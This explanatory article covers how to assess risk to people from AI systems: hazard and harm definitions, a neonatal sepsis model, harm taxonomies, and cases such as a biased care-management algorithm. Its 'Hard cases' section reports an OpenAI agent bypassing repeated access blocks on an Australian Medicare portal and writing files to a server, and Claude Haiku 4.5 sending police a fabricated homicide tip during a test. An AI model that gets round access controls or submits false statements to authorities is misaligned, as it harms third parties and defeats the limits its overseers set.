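# Assessing Risk to People in the Design of AI Systems

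## Harm, hazard and risk: the terms and a running example

Assessing risk to people in the design of an AI system means working out, before and while a team builds it, who it could hurt, in what way, how likely that is, and which design changes would prevent it. Engineers have asked these questions about aircraft and nuclear plants for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them, but writers on machine learning have used it loosely. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) observed that the literature uses the terms harm, failure and risk without agreed definitions or an agreed account of how they relate.

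The international standards organisations ISO and IEC wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards for any kind of product. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft standard for comment, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026). It uses the core terms of Guide 51, with a few altered to suit AI. Both documents define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Risk to people is therefore the probability that a system harms people, combined with how badly it harms them.

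The shorter phrase "human risk" can mislead here, because in cybersecurity it usually means the danger that careless or deceived employees pose to their employer. Rahman (2025), in *Why human behaviour is the real cyber battleground*, describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade settled on phishing, data loss and public Wi-Fi as its top three human risks. Similarly, Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity*, reviewed methods for measuring how the psychology, habits and momentary state of staff open an organisation to attack. The advisory firm Forrester, in *Human Risk Management MythBusters*, defines the aim of "human risk management" more broadly, as reducing risk "posed by and to people", but the inputs it lists, such as security behaviour and digital exposure, still concern the workforce's part in security.

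The same conduct can matter in both fields. Papatsaroucha and colleagues count overreliance on AI output among the human vulnerabilities. A hospital's security officer would see a clinician who trusts that output too readily as a weak point in the hospital's defences. Someone assessing risk to people would see the clinician's trust as one step towards a patient's injury, and the patient as the one who needs protecting. CEN and CENELEC make this distinction in the scope of their draft, which they do not intend for managing risk "faced by organizations".

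### A warning system for sepsis

Developers at University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, designed a machine-learning model for infants born at 32 weeks of pregnancy or earlier. These infants are prone to late-onset sepsis, a bloodstream infection that sets in some days after birth and can be fatal. Van den Berg and colleagues (2023) explain in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* that the first symptoms are nonspecific and laboratory testing is often delayed. The developers want the system to alert clinicians before anyone suspects an infection, so that testing and treatment can start sooner.

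The model uses an infant's heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the hospital records minute by minute. Every hour it estimates the likelihood that the infant is developing sepsis, and the system raises an alarm when that likelihood passes a set threshold. A clinician then decides whether to order tests and how to treat the infant.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which uses the system as a case study in hazard analysis, calls the model a linear regression. But the system's developers tried three techniques and report their main result for logistic regression. Both kinds of regression multiply each input by a weight and add the products to get a sum, *z*. Linear regression returns *z*, which can be any number. Logistic regression returns 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1 and can therefore stand for a probability. This difference does not affect any of the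 hazards that Rismani and colleagues discuss.

The case study includes a data collection team, a data processing team and the manager of the hospital database, as well as the developers and clinicians. Physicians also worked with the developers to make the model clinically appropriate.

### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC define harm as any injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. CEN and CENELEC count damage to property or the environment only where it can lead to harm to people, and they add interference with fundamental rights, which they define as impairing the protection a right gives. A hazardous situation is the step between hazard and harm, a circumstance that exposes people to the hazard.

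*Safety Gate*, from the German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), works through a case from the EU's register of dangerous consumer goods that shows the links in order. A manufacturer has made the head of a locksmith's hammer from unsuitable material, so it can break and throw off pieces. This hazard exists even while the hammer lies in a drawer. The hazardous situation begins when someone picks up the hammer to drive a nail into a wall. Then the head breaks, which ISO and IEC would call a hazardous event. The harm occurs when a piece flies into the user's eye and blinds it. The chain can stop at any point, since the head may hold for years or the piece may miss.

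An AI model that only displays a warning is harder to fit into the scheme, since it has no moving parts and touches nobody. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* discusses this problem for medical devices. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for those devices, gives incorrect information as an example of a hazard. This often confuses people, because a wrong display can injure someone only indirectly, as one element in a chain of causes.

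In the sepsis system, one such chain begins with a hazard, which is a model that can return a low likelihood of sepsis for an infant who has it. The hazardous situation arises when such an infant is on the ward and the clinicians rely on the system to alert them. No alarm sounds, the clinician orders the blood test too late, the infection advances, and the infant suffers lasting injury or dies. Rismani and colleagues trace a similar chain from output that falls short of performance requirements to loss of life. A false alarm starts a different chain, in which a clinician who does not understand the reason for the alarm orders the wrong test or makes the wrong diagnosis.

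The hammer injures directly, whereas on the ward the infection injures the infant and the fault in the AI system takes away a chance to stop it. A designer therefore has to ask what happens to the infant when people act, or fail to act, on the model's output, because asking only what the model could do to the infant would reveal nothing.

This also leaves assessors some freedom in what they call a "hazard". Rismani and colleagues use the word for inadequate output when they examine how developers build the model, and for a clinician's misdiagnosis when they examine its use. Both are potential sources of harm, and an assessor who records either one still has to trace how it could lead to harm.

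### Probability and severity

The chain describes how harm could come about, and risk expresses how much there is to worry about. The definition of risk shared by Guide 51 and prEN 18228 is also law in the EU, under *Article 3* of the AI Act. According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far the harm can be avoided or limited.

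BAuA put numbers on the hammer. After a strength test, the assessors put the probability that the head breaks during its expected lifetime at 1/10. The user's upper body takes up about a tenth of the half-sphere in front of the wall, so a piece hits the user with probability 1/10. The head makes up about a third of the upper body and the eyes about a twentieth of the head. The probability of the whole scenario is the product:

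1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

Each fraction after the first is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the fractions is valid only if they are read this way. The product leaves out the user's chance of avoiding the injury, for example by wearing goggles or turning their head quickly. BAuA concede that such an assessment is subjective and ask assessors to document it well.

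Severity measures how bad the possible consequences are. For consumer products, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sorts harms into four levels, from minor injuries treatable with first aid to injuries that are or could be fatal. Permanent blindness in one eye is level 3. A grid then combines severity with probability into a rating of low, medium, high or serious. In part of the grid, one step up in severity offsets a tenfold fall in probability. For example, a level 3 injury with a probability of 1/6,000 is rated high, as are a level 2 injury at ten times that probability and a level 4 injury at a tenth of it.

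A risk assessment needs to consider both how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. The guidelines that this regulation replaced, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), give the example of a hammer with a weak head and a weak grip. An assessor who considered only the worst injury would focus on the head, because its fragments can blind, while one who considered only likelihood might focus on the grip and overlook the eye injuries.

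The consumer grid does not govern medical devices, but the same reasoning applies on the ward. The severity is clear because the worst outcome is death. The probability is the product of four chances: that an infant develops sepsis, that the model misses it, that the clinicians then miss it too, and that the delay injures the infant. Most of the hammer's fractions came from geometry, but these figures would have to come from patient records and from observing clinicians at work. The third is especially hard to estimate because clinicians who have grown used to the alarm may watch an infant less closely while no alarm sounds. An assessor therefore cannot simply use the figure from a ward that has no such system.

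The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. ISO/IEC call this a misunderstanding, because every product carries some risk, even if it is low. They recommend replacing the word wherever possible with a description of what the product does, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

### Roles and stages

CEN and CENELEC use the AI Act's terms for the organisations involved. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses the system under its own authority. A user is a person who interacts with the system once it is in operation. An affected person is anyone the system harms directly or indirectly, whether or not they use it.

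On the neonatal ward, the clinicians are the users and the infants are the people whom a missed infection would affect. The infants cannot switch the system off, question its output or report that it has failed, so an assessment that gathered only the users' views would leave out the people the system could harm most. The hospital that puts the system into use is the deployer. Under prEN 18228 an organisation can put a system into service for its own use, so the hospital would also be the provider if it developed the model and ran it under its own name. A company that bought the model and sold it to other hospitals under its own brand would be the provider for those hospitals.

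The draft covers a system's life cycle from conception through retirement and divides it where the provider first places the system on the market or puts it into service. Everything earlier is pre-market, including any temporary trial under real-world conditions. Installation, use, maintenance, repair, modification and decommissioning are post-market. The published work on the sepsis model is pre-market. Van den Berg and colleagues built the model from the records of infants admitted between 2008 and 2019 and then simulated the alarms on the same kind of data, so no clinician in that study acted on an alarm. Hazards can enter at either stage. For example, the data processing team might choose an unsuitable variable years before the system is first used, or a hospital might change how it records heart rate years after first use.

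### Where the practice comes from

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues trace safety engineering as a discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many losses and accidents came from human factors and avoidable design flaws. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part or step can fail and ranks the failures, dates from the 1940s, and engineers later used it in the Apollo programme. Methods of this kind treat an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors. That model fits software poorly, because programs can interact dangerously even when none of them has failed. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different model, in which safety is a property of the whole system and depends on constraints that people and machines place on its behaviour. Leveson and John Thomas built System-Theoretic Process Analysis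 (STPA) on this model to look for hazards in how people, organisations and machines control one another.

Machine learning practitioners came to the subject later, having traditionally judged models by a narrow set of performance measures, such as accuracy on test data. As reports of harm accumulated, researchers began to propose impact assessments, which examine how an algorithm may affect people in the setting where an organisation uses it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon cite a 2018 framework by Reisman and colleagues and a 2021 method for human rights impact assessment by Mantelero and Esposito. This work drew attention to harms other than bodily injury, such as loss of privacy, which the older engineering methods had seldom covered. prEN 18228 combines the two approaches by keeping Guide 51's chain from hazard to harm and including fundamental rights in the definition of harm.

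## What counts as harm, and who can be harmed

Guide 51's definition of harm suits physical products such as hammers, because a doctor or an insurer can inspect the damage they cause, such as a blinded eye or a broken window. Software that ranks, recommends or refuses can leave a person worse off without any such visible damage, so researchers and standards bodies have widened the definition in different ways.

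### From injury to interference

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews how computing researchers describe the harms of algorithms. It defines these harms as "adverse lived experiences" resulting from a system's operation in the world. In one psychological example, a person kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app what had happened. In another, a photo app showed someone a picture of their dead mother during the working day, and they could not concentrate afterwards. Other examples are social. Researchers found that speech recognition systems misheard Black speakers at nearly twice the rate of white speakers (word error rates of 0.35 and 0.19), and some users change the way they talk to get a usable answer.

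An assessor using Guide 51 might record the distress as damage to health if it were severe enough, but would have no obvious way to record that a person has to change their speech. The definition used by Shelby and colleagues covers this. Its weakness is that it covers only what people experience, and they may experience nothing when a system wrongs them without their knowledge.

CEN and CENELEC avoided this difficulty by relying on law. They added interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm in *AI Risk Management*. These are the rights protected by EU law, including those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The interference can be physical, psychological, societal or economic.

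Two notes in the draft extend what counts as interference. Under one, interference requires no detriment, so someone who opens another person's personal information without consent interferes with that person's privacy even if nothing further comes of it. Under the other, an assessor can take affected people's perceptions into account, because these can match what a court would decide, but they are not decisive.

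A designer has to find out what protection a right gives before asking whether the system impairs it. Some rights are absolute, while others permit interference under certain conditions. Only some rights bind private companies as well as the state, so it matters whether a ministry or a bank will use the system. One system can also affect several rights. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an expert note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026) gives the example of companion robots in education. A robot that talks with children may suggest values to them, which could affect their right to education and their freedom of thought and religion.

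The definition is so broad that it counts as harm both a nurse opening the wrong infant's chart without permission and the death of an infant whose infection the model missed. It does not distinguish between the two, so the assessor has to do that when judging severity.

The definition may be too narrow in another respect. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) analysed 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms in *Move Fast and Mend Things* and found people grieving because a company had discontinued their AI companion. Under the draft standard, this grief counts as harm only if it damages someone's health or interferes with a right. Rowe and colleagues count even fear and anxiety about AI as significant setbacks. A team designing a companion app would want to know about the grief whether or not it meets the standard's definition, so it makes sense to collect people's experiences before applying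 that definition.

### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

A faulty AI system can also hurt the organisation behind it, through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. CEN and CENELEC exclude these risks from their draft, but some hazard analyses of AI include them. In STPA, a loss occurs when something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated, and stakeholders value their reputations as well as their lives. Rismani and colleagues therefore list both the death or injury of an infant, which they label "safety-critical", and loss of reputation for the physician in charge, which they label "performance-related". They also use the second label for economic losses to organisations.

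The physician is a borderline case because they are both a person and a member of the hospital's staff. Shelby and colleagues include damage to reputation among harms to well-being. Under the draft standard, such damage would count as harm only if it injured the physician's health or interfered with a right. A hospital's loss of standing or money is clearly an organisational risk.

The two kinds of risk should be analysed together, partly because they often share a cause. Rismani and colleagues link both the infant's injury and the physician's loss of credibility to a model whose output nobody can interpret. Concern for reputation may also affect the infant's care. A physician who fears blame for ignoring an alarm might order a blood test for the infant that they consider unnecessary. An analyst who left reputation out entirely could miss this.

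If a team uses one combined list of risks to the organisation and to people when deciding which risks to reduce, it may choose measures that protect the organisation but do nothing for the people at risk. For example, a provider could state in the manual that clinicians must never rely on the absence of an alarm. This warning might help the provider in court, but it would not lead anyone to suspect an infection sooner.

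Organisational risk also depends on whether anyone discovers the harm and can afford to complain. A hospital might pay heavily for one publicised error and nothing for a hundred that nobody traces to the model. A team that ranked risks by their cost to the hospital would put those hundred errors last.

The case for analyzing harm to people together with other losses is therefore persuasive when a team is looking for hazards, but weak when it is deciding which risks to accept. In STPA, analysts link every hazard to specific losses, so they can trace all the losses together and then judge the risks to people separately.

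### Who can be affected

The draft standard counts people as "affected" whether the harm comes from the system's intended use or from foreseeable misuse. "Stakeholder" is a much wider term that includes regulators and anyone who can influence a decision or believes that it affects them. A provider could therefore consult stakeholders without consulting anyone the system might harm.

Users are the easiest group to identify, and the system can harm them too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that becomes a person's trusted partner and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour. Other people don't use the system but depend on a decision made with it, such as the infants on the ward or applicants for a loan. Bystanders may have no connection with the user or the decision. For example, an image generator might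 reproduce a private photograph from its training data, exposing someone who may never have heard of the product.

Some people are harmed before the system has any users. In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) group the harms of large language models by stage of development, starting with the work of building them. They cite an estimate that more than 450,000 workers worldwide label data and rate model output, and are paid a median of $2.10 an hour. They also cite reports that some workers who label graphic or hateful text have symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. These workers seem to fall outside the word "affected" as CEN and CENELEC use it, because they tie it to the system's use. Yet a design team decides how much disturbing material people must label, and could reduce the harm by requiring less.

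#### Vulnerable groups

CEN and CENELEC call a group vulnerable if its members' socio-economic circumstances or legally protected characteristics increase their risk. Everyone under 18 belongs to such a group. People can also be vulnerable because their livelihood depends on the system's decisions, or because they cannot obtain an explanation or compensation. Vulnerability may be temporary, as when someone falls ill, migrates or loses a job, so an assessor has to consider the circumstances in which people will encounter the system as well as list permanently vulnerable groups. For example, many people apply for loans when their finances are at their worst.

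Every patient in the sepsis system is an infant, so all of them are vulnerable, and the designers need to look for differences within the group. Mantelero warns that AI used in personalised medicine can harm the rights to health and non-discrimination if it under-represents some groups. Here, the designers would need to check whether some kinds of infant were rare in the Utrecht records, and whether the model misses more infections among them.

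#### People nobody can list

Some harms spread so widely that an assessor could never name everyone affected. Weidinger and colleagues describe an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Anyone who sold shares during the fall may have lost money, and many more people were misinformed.

Harm can also build up from effects too small to notice in any one person's use. Weidinger and colleagues point out that such effects may become visible only across a whole society. CEN and CENELEC provide for "proxies", such as advocacy organisations or ombudspersons, to represent the people likely to be affected. A proxy can speak for people who are absent or do not know that the system affects them, but a designer still has to consider whether the proxy shares their interests.

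### Two lists of harms

Researchers have compiled taxonomies to help designers think of harms they would otherwise overlook. Shelby and colleagues used 172 articles and frameworks to build one that covers all kinds of algorithmic systems. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined earlier taxonomies into one for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video.

| Taxonomy | Category | What it covers |
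|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Representational | Beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies |
| | Allocative | Unequal access to opportunities, resources or money |
| | Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| | Interpersonal | Loss of agency, violence through technology, damage to health and well-being, loss of privacy |
| | Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment |
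| Weidinger and colleagues | Representation and toxicity | Misrepresentation of groups, and abusive or hateful content |
| | Misinformation | Inaccurate or misleading content that gives people false beliefs |
| | Information and safety | Exposure of private or hazardous information |
| | Malicious use | Help for people who are trying to cause harm |
| | Human autonomy and integrity | Loss of human agency or of meaningful human control |
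| | Socioeconomic and environmental | Greater inequality, and damage to employment, innovation or the environment |

Shelby and colleagues mostly sort harms by what happens to people. Weidinger and colleagues sort them partly by how they come about. Their category "malicious use", for example, describes how harm is caused but doesn't specify what the victim suffers. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a coworker. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy classes this as violence through technology, a form of interpersonal harm. In Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy it fits most naturally under malicious use, and a designer would start by asking how easily the system produces such pictures.

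The list by Shelby and colleagues is therefore more useful for working out who might be harmed and how, while the one by Weidinger and colleagues is better for planning tests, which is what they made it for. They used it to sort every safety evaluation of generative AI they could find up to October 2023. They found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 60 of these covered only text, and they found no evaluations for video in any category. The counts are now three years old, but a team can sort its own tests the same way to see which categories have none.

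Neither list fits the sepsis system well. Shelby and colleagues would classify a missed infection as diminished health and well-being, which they place under interpersonal harm. Few clinicians would look there for the death of an infant. The nearest category in the other taxonomy is misinformation, because an alarm that fails to sound can leave the clinician with a false belief. A team that went through either list by category might spend an hour on culture and the environment and only a few minutes on the delayed blood test.

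Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that a taxonomy can hinder practitioners' imagination and divert attention from harms it omits. Their sources were mainly academic, reflected Eurocentric views, and left out the work of community advocates. Rowe and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by building a taxonomy from Reddit posts without starting from any existing list. Their 12 categories covered the risks experts had already identified and added finer detail, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation.

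Rowe and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to find Reddit posts describing AI harms, also has limitations. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. When the researchers checked a sample of the flagged posts, only 70% described AI harms, although they expected later steps to remove many of the errors. The method can also miss harm to people who cannot post, such as preterm infants, whose parents may never learn that a model was involved.

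A list of harms can remind a designer that people lose opportunities or privacy, but the designer still has to work out which people a particular system could harm, through what chain of events, and how often. Rismani and colleagues start a hazard analysis by using taxonomies, sector regulations and participatory research to decide which losses matter, and then look for causes.

### Hard cases

Suppose a shop installs cameras with face recognition and tells nobody. No customer notices, and the shop treats everyone as before. Under Guide 51, no harm has occurred. Shelby and colleagues define harm as adverse experience, which the customers have not had, yet their taxonomy lists collecting data without consent as a privacy violation. CEN and CENELEC give covert surveillance as an example of interference that a person need not be aware of. Their approach is better for a designer, because otherwise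 the shop could reduce the harm by hiding its cameras more carefully.

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was repeatedly blocked by Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agent bypassed the blocks, entered non-public areas and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. OpenAI (2026) apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* and said its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

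*OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model reached the records of individual patients or clients. OpenAI informed the responsible agency, Services Australia, nearly three months after the event. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) notes that the Australian prime minister criticised the company's response.

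The European draft's definitions give a fairly clear result, although the draft does not govern this case. If the agent read only statistics, it injured nobody and probably interfered with nobody's privacy, so the event caused no known harm to people. An agent that bypasses access controls is still a hazard, and patients would have been in a hazardous situation if it could have reached their records. The review's finding would be more reassuring if OpenAI could show that the agent could not have reached them. The organisations did suffer, since the government had an intruder on its server and OpenAI drew public criticism. An assessor who judged severity by the publicity could easily overestimate the harm to people in June and underestimate the harm the same behaviour might do on another server.

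#### The false tip

In a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model sent, which said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the named street, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

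Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That description is reasonable on the known facts, because no detective acted on the tip and nobody came under suspicion.

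The tip could have done more harm than it did. If it had reached the police, investigators might have wasted time on it, the victim's family might have hoped for news, and a resident of that street might have had to answer questions. None of these people used Claude or had agreed to take part in a test. The police website's spam filter protected them, but Anthropic could not be sure that the next form would have one. An assessor who considered only Claude's users would have found no one at risk, even though the model could reach strangers through any web form.

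#### A correct refusal of credit

Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that an applicant would fail to repay a loan, and the bank refuses. The applicant is disappointed and may have to give up a plan or sell a car. This is a detriment, but the refusal alone is not harm under the draft standard, because it injures nobody's health and the EU Charter contains no right to a loan. By contrast, the shop with hidden cameras interferes with its customers' rights even though they suffer no detriment.

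Even if the prediction is accurate, the refusal could still count as harm. The model could rely on the applicant's ethnic origin, which could be discrimination even if the applicant would never have repaid. Shelby and colleagues would also examine whether the bank withholds credit from historically marginalised groups more than from others. The refusal could also meet the definition by affecting someone's health, for instance if it left them unable to pay for treatment. An assessor therefore needs to know what information the model uses, how refusals are spread across groups and what applicants do after a refusal, none of which is included in the model's accuracy score.

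## How assessing risk to people differs from technical safety review

A technical safety review checks whether a system, or one of its components, meets its specification for accuracy, robustness, security or the absence of dangerous capabilities. An assessment of risk to people uses the results of such reviews, but its purpose is to identify whom the system could hurt once people start to rely on it.

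For the sepsis model, a technical review would measure how many infections the model detects in past records, how well it works when a sensor comes loose, and whether an outsider could tamper with its output. Someone assessing the risk to the infants would need all of those results, but would also need to know what the clinicians do when an alarm sounds, what they stop doing when none sounds, and what happens to the infants as a result.

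| | Technical safety review | Assessment of risk to people |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | The model, or the product that contains it | The product together with its users, the people it affects and the organisations around it |
| Question | Does it meet its specification? | Whom could it hurt, how badly, and how likely is that? |
| Evidence | Benchmarks, stress tests, simulated attacks, code inspection | The same test results, plus hazard analysis, observation of use, consultation and records of past harm |
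| Who judges | Engineers, testers and technical auditors | A team that includes experts in the field of use, and a named person or body that accepts the remaining risk |
| What counts as passing | Results reach the specified values | The remaining risk meets criteria fixed beforehand |

### Why passing a review is not enough

The case for keeping the two tasks apart rests on three premises:

1. Harm arises from a system's interaction with people and organisations.
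2. A technical review tests the system against a specification.
3. A specification can be wrong, or can leave out some of the people the system affects.

Passing the review therefore does not show that the risk to people is acceptable. Most systems that pass may be harmless, however, and the tests may still be worth running.

Testers can find some harms by examining the model alone, such as when a language model repeats a private address from its training data. But the danger to the person who lives there depends on who uses the model and what they want the address for.

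*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI Nancy Leveson's principle that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Reliability here means how consistently a component does what its designers specified. Dobbe uses crime-prediction software to show why reliability is not sufficient. Developers can adjust such a model until its output satisfies a measure of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and the developers may use the arrest records to train the next version. Training on those records would reintroduce the bias, which no test of the first model would have revealed.

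A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable, because other parts can make up for the failures. Suppose the sepsis model crashed every week, but each time a distinct tone sounded at once and the nurses returned to their previous observation schedule. The infants would face little extra risk. Dobbe therefore recommends that designers expect AI models to fail and examine what happens when they do.

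A specification can leave something out, as a 2016 crash in Florida illustrates. A Tesla with Autopilot switched on failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road ahead, and the car's driver died. Dobbe recounts that US accident investigators found Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. A review that tested only what the system was designed to detect would not have tested for a crossing lorry. The investigators also blamed a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

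Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers often confuse safety with meeting the designer's intent. In engineering, a system requirement states what the system must do to satisfy the people who want it. Safety concerns the harm that could result even if the system met that requirement. In Khlaaf's example, one system requirement for an automated car is that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement derived from this is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can test both requirements, but they would only think to write the second after considering other road users.

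### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can meet its specification both before and after a hospital adopts it and still make patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this mathematically and illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer clinic. The clinic wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients at the end of life because of its side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

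Some invented figures show what happens to the model's test score. A clinic has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group would still survive, but only 20 of the fast group would.

A common measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. While the clinic treats everyone, 60% of survivors have slow tumours and 60% of those who die have fast ones:

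AUC = 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60

Once the clinic follows the model, three quarters of survivors have slow tumours and two thirds of those who die have fast ones:

AUC = 3/4 × 2/3 + ½ × (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) ≈ 0.71

Twenty more patients have died within six months, and the model's score has gone up because the patients who lost their treatment were the ones it had predicted would die.

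A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients the model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one. Their recorded outcomes then look more like everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this decline would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

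Checking a model's calibration cannot show that the model helps patients. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not changed patients' outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. If calibration gets worse, the model may have helped patients or harmed them.

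The proof covers a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single two-valued feature. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, so the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, though the simulations don't show how often it does. The developers of the sepsis model could face a version of it if early antibiotics cleared some infections before a laboratory could confirm them, because the hospital would then record the alarms for those infections as false.

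### The care-management algorithm

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients given the same risk score.

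The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the reasoning that people who need more care cost more.

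Obermeyer and colleagues tested this reasoning by comparing patients with the same score, R. If H is a measure of health, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

which means that Black and white patients with equal scores are, on average, equally ill. They ran the same comparison for costs. On costs, the algorithm did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. On health it did badly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

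Both results can hold because the health system spends, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and mistrust. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs. A technical review that checked cost predictions for each race, and confirmed that race was not an input, would have passed it.

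In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study shows that the software ranked sicker people below healthier ones for help that both might have needed. It does not show how much illness the algorithm caused, because it measured who was ill, not who would have benefited from the programme.

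Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The choice of what to predict mattered far more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

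The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Within days of publication, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to stop using it or show that there was no problem (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). UnitedHealth defended the product. That December, two US senators asked federal agencies and the five leading health insurers what they were doing about bias in such algorithms (Becker's Hospital Review, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

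### What developers write down

Developers often publish a short document called a model card, which describes what a model does and where it falls short. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers all 461,181 cards available in July 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of these, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any specific risk.

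Rao and colleagues compared the risks on these cards with 967 risks described by researchers and collected in the MIT Risk Repository, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
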